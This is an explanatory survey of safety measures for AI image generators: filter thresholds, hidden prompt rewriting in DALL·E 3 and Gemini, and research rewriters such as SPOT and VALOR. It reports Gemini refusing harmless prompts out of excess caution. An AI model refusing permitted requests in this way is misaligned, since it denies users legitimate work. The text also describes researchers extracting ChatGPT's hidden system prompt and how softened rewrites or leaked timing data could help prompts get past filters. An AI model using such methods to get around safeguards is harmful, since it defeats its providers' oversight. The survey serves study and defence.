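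Another drawback is speed. The 7-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues tested took several hundred times as long per prompt as Latent Guard. Its accuracy of about 75% on explicit wording is a poor guide to current models, which are far more capable. OpenAI reported that its prompt check in April 2026 would have caught 77% of violating images made in standard mode, but its system cards for versions 2.0 and 2.5 don't include a false-positive rate for the prompt checks.

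### Choosing a threshold

Any filter that produces a score needs a threshold, and a stricter threshold misses fewer harmful prompts but blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The filter catches 900 harmful prompts and misses 100. It also blocks 1% of the 999,000 harmless prompts, or 9,990. Only 900 of its 10,890 blocks, about 8%, are correct.

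The provider could make the filter less strict. If this lowered the false-positive rate to 0.1% and the recall to 70%, the filter would block 700 harmful prompts and 999 harmless ones, so 41% of its blocks would be correct. It would let through 300 harmful prompts instead of 100. A stricter setting, with a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 5%, would miss 20 harmful prompts but block 49,950 harmless ones.

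With r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and b for the share of prompts that are harmful, the general formula is

share of blocks that are correct = rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b))

The false-positive rate in this example would have to be about 0.09% for half of the blocks to be correct, with recall still at 90%. All the filters that Kim and colleagues tested had false-positive rates well above that. The table applies their results for standard American English to the same million prompts.

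| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 30.0% | 0.21% | 300 | 2,098 | 12.5% |
| Latent Guard | 37.3% | 3.79% | 373 | 37,862 | 1.0% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 71.6% | 15.58% | 716 | 155,644 | 0.5% |

These are three different filters, but two other studies show how much the threshold can change the results of just one of them. In Qi and colleagues' test, the NSFW Text Classifier caught 75% of the sexual prompts from I2P and blocked 35% of harmless captions. Li and colleagues held the same classifier to a false-positive rate of 5%, and it caught only 11% of I2P's nudity prompts. The two groups did not use identical prompts, so the threshold may not account for the whole difference. Still, a recall figure means little without the corresponding false-positive rate.

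A rate of 5%, or one harmless request blocked in 20, is common in research but would be very high for a product. Research tests are often too small to measure lower rates. Li and colleagues used 300 harmless prompts, so each mistake changed the rate by a third of a percentage point. The Moderation API's 0.21% in the table comes from five mistakes among 2,400 prompts. To measure a rate near 0.09% reliably, a provider would need tens of thousands of harmless prompts, preferably from its own users.

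A provider can set a different threshold for each category, accepting many mistaken blocks to stop sexual images of children but few to stop cartoon violence. Writing a policy for a language model involves the same choice, even if the model answers only yes or no, because a ban on "any blood" will block more prompts, both harmful and harmless, than a ban on "graphic injuries".

Because InGuard gives graded scores, it can alter a prompt's embedding instead of blocking the prompt. Wang and colleagues set separate blocking levels for sexual and gory content and adjusted them for each image generator. InGuard blocks prompts that score at or above those levels. For prompts in the middle range and requests for the protected characters, it removes the risky part from the embedding. If the classifier wrongly flags one of these prompts, the user gets a somewhat different picture instead of a refusal.

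## Prompt rewriting in products

Prompt rewriting removes the risky part of a request and lets the rest go ahead, roughly as InGuard does, but it edits the text rather than the embedding. In commercial products, the same step usually serves other purposes too. A language model may add detail to improve the picture, remove things the policy forbids and vary the people who appear, all in the same rewrite. A user who gets an unexpected picture has no easy way to tell which of these changes caused it.

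In 2022, OpenAI introduced a technique that made DALL·E 2's pictures of people more diverse when a prompt such as "firefighter" specified neither race nor gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI said only that the technique worked "at the system level". *Shining a Light on "Shadow Prompting"* (Salvaggio, 2023) reports that researchers Thao Phan and Fabian Offert found evidence that DALL·E 2 was inserting words into users' prompts, such as adding "black" or "woman" to "doctor". With DALL·E 3, OpenAI described the practice openly and also used it for safety.

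### From request to image in DALL·E 3

Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, recorded the data that ChatGPT sent to their browser, including messages that the interface never displayed. One harmless request went through these steps:

1. The user asked ChatGPT to create an image of a fluffy cat.
2. ChatGPT's language model combined the request with its system prompt, a set of standing instructions from OpenAI that the user does not see.
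3. The model wrote a call to the image tool, a short piece of structured text with a new prompt and a picture size. The new prompt had about 60 words. The cat now had long grey and white fur and a bushy tail, and it was lounging on a sunny window ledge near some house plants and a light blue curtain.
4. The system detected the call and passed the new prompt to DALL·E 3, which returned a picture.
5. A hidden message told the language model that the user could already see the picture, so it should not repeat the description. ChatGPT then replied with one sentence about a very fluffy cat on a sunny ledge.

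Any rewriting for safety happens in the third step, and the system prompt determines what the model should remove. OpenAI wrote that the process removed the names of public figures, gave people specific attributes and described branded objects in generic terms. Villa and colleagues got the language model to repeat its instructions, both in ChatGPT and through the API. Both versions ruled out pictures of public figures. The API's version also encouraged diversity, which ChatGPT's did not mention. A language model can invent instructions when asked for them, so the researchers repeated the request to the API several times and compared the answers.

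Some of the rules left much to the model's judgement. Salvaggio quotes one, "Do not create any imagery that would be offensive", and asks to whom it would be offensive.

Developers who used DALL·E 3 through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, got a similar step. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* shows the prompt "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" rewritten to include a setting sun, the Space Needle, Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. The default rewriting instructions also contained safety guidance, which Microsoft intended to reduce requests for copyrighted characters, public figures and sexual, hateful, violent or self-harm content. Azure's content filter then evaluated the prompt. Developers could not turn off or customise the rewriting, but Azure returned the new prompt with the image, in a field named "revised_prompt".

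Because a language model writes the new prompt, the same request can produce different text each time. Villa and colleagues saw DALL·E 3 reject a prompt and later accept it, or the reverse, and they suspect the rewriting caused this. Rewriting is also much slower than a filter such as Latent Guard. In tests with 362 ordinary image requests, GPT-4o finished writing within 4.8 seconds in all but five cases.

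### Replacing a public figure's name

OpenAI published three examples of requests from which ChatGPT had removed a name.

| Name in the request | Replacement | What stayed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un | "A political leader" | A beach in Hawaii, a floral shirt and a ukulele |
| LeBron James | "A professional basketball player" | Riding as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby |
| Nelson Mandela | "a well-respected elderly black politician" | A Black Panther suit |

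A blocklist would have stopped all three requests. Rewriting gives the user a picture of the scene with a stranger in it, which is useful only if they wanted a politician on a beach and didn't care which one.

OpenAI used these examples to illustrate a problem, however: the early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew a public figure even after rewriting had removed the name. If one person dominates the training images that fit a description, the result will probably resemble that person. The text that replaced Mandela's name kept his age, skin colour, profession and reputation, and few people fit that description better. A vaguer description would make a likeness less likely but preserve less of the user's request.

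OpenAI also measured how often public figures still appeared. A trial with early users produced more than 100,000 requests, and about 3,500 images contained a public figure. The company took 500 prompts from the trial that it had found likely to produce a public figure and ran them through the launch version of DALL·E 3. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Outcome | Share | Prompts out of 500 |
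|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% | 169 |
| The image component refused | 29.0% | 145 |
| An image without a public figure | about 36.5% | about 182 |
| An image with a public figure | about 0.7% | 3 or 4 |

Only about 37% of the prompts led to an image that the user could see, and about one in 50 of those images showed a public figure. Refusals therefore account for much of the low final rate. OpenAI did not run the test without rewriting, so it is unclear how many of the 182 acceptable images would have shown a public figure without it. The results also don't show how many refusals were mistakes. Some of the 314 refused requests may have been harmless, because the prompts came from real use and were less explicit requests for public figures than OpenAI's synthetic ones.

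### How much rewriting softens a prompt

A rewriter can weaken harsh content even when no rule covers it, because the language model's developer trained it to avoid such language. Villa and colleagues call this softening. To measure it, they ran the original and rewritten prompts through OpenAI's Moderation API, which scored each text from 0 to 1 in 11 categories of harm.

These scores form a list of numbers, O for the original prompt and R for the rewritten one. A list like this has a direction, which reflects the mix of harms, and a length, which reflects how strong they are overall. The length, written |O| or |R|, is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. The researchers compared the directions with the same cosine formula that Latent Guard uses and the lengths with a percentage:

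theme similarity = (O · R) ÷ (|O| × |R|)

change in harm = (|R| − |O|) ÷ |O| × 100%

An example with only two categories shows how they work. Suppose the original prompt scores 0.8 for violence and 0.6 for self-harm, and the rewritten one scores 0.24 and 0.10. The lengths are √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1 and √(0.0576 + 0.01) = 0.26, so

theme similarity = (0.8 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.10) ÷ (1 × 0.26) ≈ 0.97

change in harm = (0.26 − 1) ÷ 1 × 100% = −74%

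The new prompt is about nearly the same harms as the old one but expresses them much more weakly.

Villa and colleagues tested 42 English adversarial prompts from earlier studies, with three different opening phrases. DALL·E 3 accepted 33 in total. Among these, harm scores fell after rewriting by a mean of 64.46% and a median of 83.72%. The mean drop is smaller because some prompts softened much less than the typical one. A harm score cannot fall by more than 100% but can rise by any amount, so one or two prompts that became harsher could have made the mean drop much smaller.

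The percentages also don't show the starting score. A drop from 0.02 to 0.002 counts as −90%, although the API would rate both texts as harmless. In a larger test, which included translations into other languages, DALL·E 3 accepted 1,750 prompts. The Moderation API flagged 19 of them before rewriting and 11 afterwards. These counts suggest that most of the accepted prompts had little harm to remove, but they are weak evidence, because the API missed most of the harmful prompts in the test by Kim and colleagues and may do worse in languages other than English.

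### Why a softened text need not mean a safe picture

One of the accepted prompts was for a photograph of a starving child with broken bones. The rewritten version described a sad, malnourished young person with visible fractures, and included a note that the picture should inspire empathy. The harm score fell by 97.81%, and the theme similarity was 74.35%. But an image model that followed the new text faithfully would still draw a starving child with broken bones, because the rewrite changed the tone of the request and kept almost everything that would be visible in a photograph.

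Whether that picture is acceptable depends on the content policy. A charity might have good reasons to want it. The harm score cannot determine whether the picture is acceptable, because it measures only the language of the prompt.

Softening could even make a harmful request harder to catch. A language model that avoids brutal words tends to choose clinical or general ones, and the image model may draw the same thing from them. The rewriter then produces the kind of harmless-sounding paraphrase that someone might write to get past a filter. A text filter that runs after the rewriter would check only this milder version.

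The text encoder may also interpret a sentence differently from the language model that wrote it. Villa and colleagues found that some adversarial prompts exploited this difference, so a rewrite that made sense to the language model still led to an image it should have prevented.

Other filters could still reject a rewritten prompt. The researchers sent the 100 rewritten prompts with the highest harm scores to DALL·E 2, which had filters of a different design. It rejected 23 of them, although DALL·E 3 had generated an image for each one. To address this problem, some research systems test each rewrite before using it. OpenAI instead relied on its output check to catch any harmful images that rewritten prompts still produced.

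### Why products rewrite harmless requests

DALL·E 3's rewriter also changed harmless requests. Without intervention, the generator mostly depicted people who looked white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the system prompt to make ChatGPT describe people more specifically and with more variety when the user had left such details open. The company calls this "grounding" a prompt.

Other researchers have found that rewriting prompts can reduce gender bias in generated pictures. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) reports a test with 14 prompts about jobs, nine of them stereotypically male and five stereotypically female. Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated four pictures for each. With the original prompts, only two of the 14 sets showed both men and women, while eight had no women and four had no men. After Claude rewrote the prompts, every set included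 the gender that had been missing or rare. One set still lacked it with ChatGPT's rewrites, compared with two for Mistral and seven for Llama.

The better rewriters described visible features of particular people. Llama, and often Mistral, analysed the bias well but failed to turn the analysis into a useful prompt. Adding the word "diverse" gives an image model little to draw, especially when the picture has only one person.

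OpenAI also tried a second rewriting pass, in which another language model revised ChatGPT's prompt. OpenAI scored how closely the results matched the behaviour it wanted, on a scale useful only for comparisons. Tuning the system prompt raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second pass by GPT-4 raised it to 75.3, and a specially trained GPT-3.5 reached 77.1. OpenAI still launched DALL·E 3 with the tuned system prompt alone, because a second pass would have added delay and complexity.

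### When the changes go wrong

OpenAI had particular trouble with what it called "over-grounding", in which the rewriter specified details unnecessarily. For a prompt about tiny potato kings in a kingdom of potatoes, the rewriter added two humans to the crowd: a middle-aged Filipino man with curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles. It had probably applied an instruction about describing people to a prompt that included none.

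One extra word in a prompt can change parts of the picture that it does not describe. OpenAI compared two prompts about an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, identical except that one called him Japanese. The word changed the man's appearance, as expected, but it also changed the blurred scenery behind him, because the image model has learned to draw the surroundings that usually accompany a word. A rewriter that adds a nationality to vary the people in a picture may unintentionally change the setting to another country.

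Attributes can also spread from one person to another. In a prompt about two musicians, OpenAI specified the ethnicity of the guitarist but not of the violinist. When the guitarist was described as Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, but the word "African" did not have this effect. A rewriter that describes only some of the people in a scene may therefore change how the others look.

Later research found less dramatic additions to everyday requests. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that DALL·E 3 turned "a family" into a family of five enjoying a sunny day in the park. DALL·E 3 and Google's Imagen rewrote every prompt in English, whatever its original language, and gave users no control over the rewriting. OpenAI's newer GPT Image, working with a small chat model, translated only some prompts and rewrote the others in their original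 language.

Rewriting meant to reduce stereotypes can also introduce them. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) examined prompts about people from various countries doing everyday activities. The rewritten prompts often specified gender, ethnicity and age, and for some activities they frequently added the word "traditional". A rewriter that associates certain nationalities with traditional dress can lead an image model to depict that dress when the original prompt might not have.

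Even without rewriting, an image model asked for "a family" has to choose details the user didn't specify, such as the number of people and the place. Rewriting becomes a more serious problem when the added words contradict the request, as in the potatoes example. A contradiction is harder to detect if the user has only implied the relevant fact.

### Gemini's historical images, February 2024

Google launched an image feature for its chatbot Gemini in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures. MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) describes racially diverse groups of Nazi-era German soldiers and non-white versions of the American Founding Fathers. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on February 22, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, and published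 an explanation the next day.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan added that the model had, over time, become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. The first fault explains the soldiers, and the second may explain complaints that Gemini would not draw certain groups at all.

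Raghavan did not mention prompt rewriting. "Tuning" could mean instructions to the chat model, further training of the image model, or both. MobileSyrup wrote that Gemini had added non-white people "to user requests", which could equally describe rewriting or the finished pictures. The feature ran on Imagen 2, and researchers later received rewritten prompts from Google's Imagen. Rewriting is therefore a plausible cause of the 2024 images, but this evidence does not show that Gemini rewrote prompts at the time.

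The cause of the failure is unconfirmed, but a simple rewriting rule could produce it. OpenAI's rule for DALL·E 2 applied to prompts that specified no race or gender. A request for the Founding Fathers specifies no race, so a rule that checks only for missing words would treat it like a request for a firefighter. To handle it correctly, the system has to recognise that the historical setting already indicates the people's race. A human illustrator would do this without thinking, but the designers of an automatic rule have to provide for it. Raghavan's article says that prompts about people in "particular cultural or historical contexts" should get an accurate response, and also mentions explicit requests, such as one for a white veterinarian with a dog.

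### Hidden changes

After the launch of DALL·E 3, The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* described rewriting as "a stealth moderation system". Salvaggio, an adviser on emerging technology at the Siegel Family Endowment, called it "shadow prompting", after shadow bans, in which social networks hide users' posts without telling them. The model receives a different prompt from the one the user wrote, and nothing in the picture shows that the prompt was changed.

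Salvaggio objected to the secrecy more than to the editing. Users whose prompts are refused know they have reached a limit, but those whose prompts are silently changed may wonder whether the system misunderstood or censored them. Silent changes also hide who decided what counts as offensive, and which groups the rules protect or overlook.

Secret prompt rewriting also hampers research. In 2022, Salvaggio found that DALL·E 2 would draw men kissing men but not women kissing women. This suggested that OpenAI was compensating for the large amount of pornography among training images of women. A test like that works only if the researcher knows which words the image model received. If a rewriter changes the prompt first, an outsider can't tell whether a result comes from a bias in the image model or a rule in the rewriter.

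Hidden changes also have advantages, some of which Salvaggio concedes. Replacing a politician's name makes misleading pictures harder to produce, and people who don't know the system is changing their prompts cannot easily work around it. For most users, rewriting is a convenience. Someone who types "a fluffy cat" may be glad to get a window ledge and some house plants without having to approve each one.

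Villa and colleagues argued against sending the rewritten prompt to the user's browser at all. ChatGPT's interface did not display the rewritten prompt, but the data sent to the browser contained its full text, along with safety errors and enough timing information to work out which stage had rejected a request. Someone looking for weaknesses could use this as feedback. A visible rewritten prompt can also expose the language model's hidden instructions. The researchers reported the leak to OpenAI, which acknowledged it. They recommended that providers send the browser only what the interface needs.

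These positions are closer than they seem. A short notice that the system has replaced a real person's name would address much of Salvaggio's complaint about ordinary users. It would reveal little to an attacker, because OpenAI had already published that rule. Timing data and details of the rejection stage help attackers far more than they help anyone else, so a provider can withhold them with little downside.

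Disclosing the full rewritten text helps attackers, but outside researchers need it too. Villa and colleagues could measure softening only because DALL·E 3's API returned the new prompts. Salvaggio suggested borrowing from recommendations on shadow bans by Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy and Technology: disclosing when moderation takes place, using hidden methods sparingly and giving independent researchers access to the data. A provider following this approach could share full texts with researchers and show everyone else a notice.

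*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes an experimental rewriter that lets users choose which population the pictures should reflect, such as that of the United States or the whole world. The system then writes separate prompts in proportions that match that population. It stores the original prompt, every rewritten version and the sources of the statistics, so that others can audit them. For a request such as "a happy person", which has no relevant statistics, it is supposed to return no demographic data instead of guessing. This kind of user control suits changes made for diversity better than changes made for safety, since a provider is unlikely to let users choose whether to remove a politician's name.

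### The visible prompt after DALL·E 3

Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 on Azure on March 4, 2026, and told customers to switch to OpenAI's GPT image models. Existing DALL·E 3 installations stopped working. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI image generation models*, a successful response from the GPT image models' API contains the creation time and the image data, but no rewritten prompt. In older guidance, Microsoft said that prompt transformation is not available for models that do not return the "revised_prompt" field. The retirement therefore ended both the compulsory rewriting and the record of it on Azure.

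OpenAI's own image API changed in the same way. *Images*, its developer reference, still lists the field but notes that GPT image models do not return it.

Developers can still see the rewritten prompt when they use a chat model that can call an image generator as a tool, as in OpenAI's Responses API. OpenAI's *Image generation* explains that the chat model automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance" and returns the new version. In the example, a developer asks for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt makes clear that the otter is wearing the scarf and adds that both animals are cute and friendly. OpenAI does not mention safety as a purpose here, though in ChatGPT the "thinking" mode can also turn an adversarial request into a safe one.

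Azure has offered this kind of image tool since Microsoft (2025) added GPT-Image-1 to its version of the Responses API. xAI's chat model similarly writes the image prompt. xAI's *Image generation* advises developers who already have the exact prompt to call the image service directly. Developers who call OpenAI's or Azure's image service directly get back an image but no rewritten prompt, so they have to trust the provider that their prompt wasn't changed.

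## Rewriting methods that check their own result

DALL·E 3's rewriter worked on the text alone, and a softened prompt could still produce a harmful image. Some research systems check the image a rewritten prompt produces and rewrite the prompt again if the image is unsafe. Their designers also had to define a good rewrite precisely enough for a program to search for one.

### The aim as a formula

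Among all prompts whose images are safe enough, the rewriter should pick the one closest in meaning to the user's:

choose c′ to minimise d(c, c′), subject to u(c′) ≤ τ

Here c is the user's prompt, c′ is a possible replacement and d is the distance in meaning between them. Because the generator's images vary from run to run, the risk, u(c′), is the average unsafety score, from 0 to 1, of the images it makes from c′. The tolerance, τ (tau), is the highest risk the provider will accept. If each violating image scores 1 and every other image 0, a prompt that yields 3 violating images in 100 has a risk of 0.03 and passes at a tolerance of 0.05. The rewriter should leave a prompt that already passes unchanged, since that keeps the distance at zero.

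*DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) reverses the problem by setting a minimum for fidelity, meaning closeness to the user's request, and looking for the lowest risk above that minimum. Neither version of the problem includes the option of refusing. When the harm is the whole point of the request, a limit on risk leads to a safe picture that may have little to do with the request, while a minimum for fidelity leads to a close match that may still be unsafe.

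### Measuring safety and fidelity

Researchers usually measure safety with automatic graders. Two common ones are Q16, which detects many kinds of inappropriate images, and NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts. A typical safety score is the share of images that at least one of them flags.

Fidelity is harder to measure, and the usual methods capture different things:

- **Prompt distance** compares the embeddings of the original and rewritten prompts. It is cheap, but it ignores the picture.
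- **The CLIP score** compares a picture with a text. CLIP has an image encoder as well as a text encoder, and a higher score means that the two embeddings are closer. The BLIP score does a similar job with another model.
- **FID** (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the overall statistics of a set of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and lower is better. It measures realism and variety. If a system gave every user the picture that somebody else had asked for, its FID would stay the same.

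A CLIP score also depends on which text researchers compare the picture with. If they use the rewritten prompt, a picture that matches it can score high even if it shows something the user never requested.

### Why greater safety requires different pictures

*SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) begins with a limit that applies to every safety method. The limit uses total variation distance, a measure of how differently two systems behave. Suppose a generator is given the same prompt with and without a safety method. For any property a picture can have, such as containing blood, each version has some probability of producing a picture with that property. The total variation distance is the largest gap between these two probabilities across all properties. It is 0 if the two versions behave identically and 1 if no picture could come from both.

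The limit is

risk with the safety method ≥ risk without it − total variation distance

If the grader answers only "safe" or "unsafe", being unsafe is itself one of the properties, so its probability can't fall by more than the largest gap. The same limit applies to graded scores, because the average score equals the probability of exceeding a cut-off, averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, and exceeding any particular cut-off is also a property.

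Lowering a prompt's risk from 0.40 to 0.05 therefore requires a total variation distance of at least 0.35. A prompt with a risk of 0.03 is already below that target and needs no change. Lee and colleagues conclude that a safety method should change only the risky prompts. The formula gives only the minimum change, and a poorly designed method can change far more. Total variation also does not measure differences in meaning, so swapping a castle for a beach can count as much as removing blood from the castle floor.

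### Theorem 3.2

Lee and colleagues call the prompts with a risk of at most τ the "τ safe set". Their Theorem 3.2 concerns an ideal rewriter, which leaves every prompt in this set unchanged and replaces any other prompt with the nearest one in the set. If several are equally near, it can choose among them at random.

The theorem has two parts. With the original generator, the average risk after rewriting is at most τ. This follows almost directly from the definition, since every prompt that reaches the generator now has a risk of at most τ. The other part covers a provider that also modifies the generator. The earlier limit then applies again, with the original generator's behaviour on the rewritten prompts as the starting point:

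average risk + average total variation distance ≥ average risk of the original generator on the rewritten prompts

The theorem assumes an ideal rewriter. To prove that one can exist, Lee and colleagues assume that the safe set is not empty and includes its boundary, that a positive share of users' prompts belong to it, and that small changes in a prompt's embedding cause only small changes in the range of pictures. Real generators may not meet the last condition. In OpenAI's example of an old man reading a newspaper, adding one word also changed the scenery behind him.

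The theorem guarantees safety for the ideal rewriter, but it does not limit how far the nearest safe prompt can be from the original, so the user may not recognise the result.

### How SPOT searches for a rewrite

Finding the true risk of every possible prompt would mean generating images from all of them. SPOT, the system that Lee and colleagues built, approximates the ideal with a cheap search over texts and a final check of the picture. With the default tolerance of 0.05, it works as follows:

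1. A language model with 7 billion parameters proposes 16 rewrites of the prompt.
2. The same model estimates the risk of each text by choosing between A for "safe" and B for "unsafe". The program converts the probabilities of the two answers into a score, P(B) ÷ (P(A) + P(B)).
3. The program calculates a cost for each rewrite and for the current prompt, and keeps the cheapest.
4. If the winner's estimated risk is still above the tolerance, the search continues from there, for up to three rounds.
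5. The generator draws one picture from the winning prompt. A second model, which can read images and has safety training, scores the picture in the same way. If the score is at most 0.05, the user gets the picture.
6. Otherwise, SPOT starts again from the user's prompt, up to a fixed number of attempts. If they all fail, it returns the last picture anyway.

The cost in step 3 is

cost = d(c, c′) + 20 × max(0, estimated risk − τ)

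The distance is the angle between the two embeddings, which ranges from 0 to π (about 3.14). A rewrite at a distance of 0.3 with an estimated risk of 0.15 has a total of 0.3 + 20 × 0.10 = 2.3. A tamer one at a distance of 0.9 with a risk of 0.04 has a total of 0.9, so the method prefers it. Once a candidate's estimated risk exceeds about 0.21, its penalty is larger than the greatest possible distance. The method will then prefer any rewrite within the tolerance, even one unrelated to the request.

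Lee and colleagues also gave the models very strict instructions. The rewriter should preserve the main subject, the number of people, the camera angle and the style, but above all it must produce a "bright, cheerful, colorful, and relaxed scene" suitable for very young children, even if this changes the original atmosphere. The image judge must reject anything that is not clearly safe for toddlers. Without rewriting, it accepted only 4.4% of the pictures from 1,000 harmful prompts, although the automatic graders usually flag only about half of such pictures.

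A policy like this can reverse the meaning of a request. In one example, the researchers wrote four disguised versions of a request for a wall defaced by xenophobic graffiti, and three of the four rewrites asked for a mural of a happy or diverse community instead. Somebody illustrating an article about racism would get the opposite of what they needed. The prompt distance may still be fairly small, because the wall, the paint and the neighbourhood remain.

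An ideal rewriter would never change its own output, since that output is already in the safe set. When Lee and colleagues ran SPOT again on its own rewrites, it left 77.9% of them unchanged, and the next pass left 90.6% unchanged. The search therefore comes fairly close to a stable answer, though that answer may not be the safe prompt nearest to the original.

### What three earlier rewriters see, and when they stop

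Three methods from 2025 differ in what the rewriter can see. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the first, VALOR, in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*. VALOR checks the prompt before deciding whether to rewrite it. A blocklist covers more than 150 words, and an embedding check compares the prompt with known unsafe phrases. Another check looks for a sensitive place combined with unsuitable behaviour. VALOR also analyses the grammar for words such as "forbidden", because an image model may draw what the prompt prohibits.

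Depending on the type of problem, VALOR instructs the language model to remove sexual or violent content, suggest more suitable behaviour for a sensitive place, or turn a prohibition into a design for a warning sign. VALOR's blocklist includes "baby" and "knife", which would cause many mistaken blocks in an ordinary filter. In VALOR, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary rewrite, and the user still gets a picture.

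In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) instead trained a single model to check the original prompt and the latest picture together. The model either accepts the picture or writes a new prompt, so it can catch a harmless-sounding prompt that produces a harmful image and leave a worrying prompt alone if the picture is fine.

To train it, the researchers first had GPT-4.1 make this decision for pictures from 3,390 harmful prompts, and the model learned to imitate the answers. They then rewarded it for improving the picture:

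reward for a picture = (1 − Q16 score) + β × CLIP score

The CLIP score measures how well the picture matches the user's original prompt, and β sets its weight. The model receives the new picture's reward minus the old one's if it rewrites the prompt, or a bonus of 0.3 if it accepts the old picture. It therefore learns to rewrite only when the expected improvement is more than 0.3. With a bonus of 0.5, the model accepted pictures too readily, and the share of flagged images after three rounds rose from 13% to 29%.

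PromptSan is the method in *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It uses no language model and, like InGuard, edits the embedding. It has two versions. PromptSan-Modify starts with a small classifier that estimates the probability, p, that the prompt is harmful. The program calculates which parts of the prompt have the strongest effect on the loss, and shifts their embeddings in the direction that reduces it:

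loss = −log(1 − p)

new embedding = old embedding − step size × gradient of the loss

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so moving the opposite way lowers p. By default, the program changes only the most influential tenth of the prompt and makes 10 adjustments. PromptSan-Suffix instead appends 20 trained vectors to any prompt that the classifier flags. An image classifier helps train these vectors, but neither version checks the finished picture.

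| Method | What it sees for each request | What it changes | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALOR | The prompt, then the picture | The words | After one rewrite and at most one redrawing |
| Iterative refinement | The original prompt and the latest picture | The words | When it accepts the picture, or after three rounds |
| PromptSan | The prompt's embedding | The embedding | After 10 adjustments, or after adding the suffix |
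| SPOT | The prompt during the search, then the picture | The words | When the picture passes, or after the last attempt |

None of these methods guarantees that the final picture has passed a check. If VALOR's first picture fails, the system adds a request for a respectful illustration style, redraws the picture once and returns the result even if it fails the second check. Iterative refinement returns the third revised picture even if the model has never accepted one. A 3-billion-parameter model accepted a picture within three rounds in only 15% of cases, so the process usually ran to the limit, while a 7-billion-parameter model accepted one in 89% of cases. A product could instead block the picture if none has passed by the last round, but it would then refuse more requests.

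### Fewer unsafe images

Lee and colleagues compared SPOT with 12 other safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The harmful prompts came from the I2P, CoProV2 and Unsafe Diffusion collections. The harmless ones were 3,000 captions from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The table shows the rewriting methods, including POSI, an earlier system that rewrites prompts without looking at pictures.

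| Method | Flagged: CoProV2 | Flagged: I2P | Flagged: Unsafe Diffusion | CLIP score on harmless captions | Harmless captions left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 51% | 36% | 52% | 33.42 | n/a |
| POSI | 16% | 15% | 19% | 28.49 | 25.9% |
| VALOR | 16% | 18% | 18% | 33.28 | 92.4% |
| Iterative refinement | 8% | 8% | 9% | 30.10 | 54.9% |
| SPOT | 4% | 6% | 4% | 33.36 | 97.7% |

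SPOT had the lowest share of flagged images on all three collections. On SDXL, a later model, it reduced the shares from 49%, 31% and 47% to 3%, 4% and 2%. On harmless captions, VALOR limited unnecessary changes well by running separate checks before rewriting, and SPOT did so by including the original prompt among the candidates. POSI rewrote about three quarters of the captions, and its pictures matched them noticeably less well.

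Zhao and colleagues' own tests of VALOR used Stable Diffusion 1.4. On 500 prompts from 4chan, the share of safe images rose from 83.2% to 99.6%. On I2P's sexual prompts it rose from 67.9% to 92.7%, though another table lists 100% for the same category. A version that rewrote every prompt without checking it first missed no harmful prompts in one test, but it also changed every harmless one. Results also depended on the language model. With the smallest, VALOR missed up to a third of the cases it should have caught in a test of ambiguous prompts.

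Xie and colleagues tested PromptSan on I2P's 4,703 prompts, using NudeNet to count exposed body parts in the resulting images. NudeNet found 659 with the unprotected model, 43 with PromptSan-Modify and 38 with PromptSan-Suffix. These counts cover only nudity. They are not comparable with shares of flagged images, because they include feet and armpits and one image can contribute several body parts.

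Combining the two versions of PromptSan made the results worse. Adjusting the embedding first and then adding the suffix left 47 body parts, while the reverse order left 201. Xie and colleagues suggest that the suffix caused the text classifier to misjudge the original prompt, which disrupted the later adjustment. If they are right, even a suffix designed for safety can make a prompt look harmless to the classifier while the picture remains unsafe, and a method that stops once the text score is good cannot detect this.

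### What the user loses

The CLIP scores in the comparison cover only harmless captions, most of which SPOT never changed. Lee and colleagues did not report a fidelity score for the harmful prompts SPOT rewrote, the only cases where the "closest in meaning" part of the formula matters. They acknowledge that preserving meaning may conflict with the tolerance when the unsafe content is inseparable from what the user wants.

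For VALOR, the CLIP score on I2P's sexual prompts rose slightly after rewriting, from 26.70 to 27.69. Zhao and colleagues do not state which prompts they compared the new pictures with. They more likely used the rewritten prompts, since it would be surprising if removing sexual content made the pictures match the original ones better.

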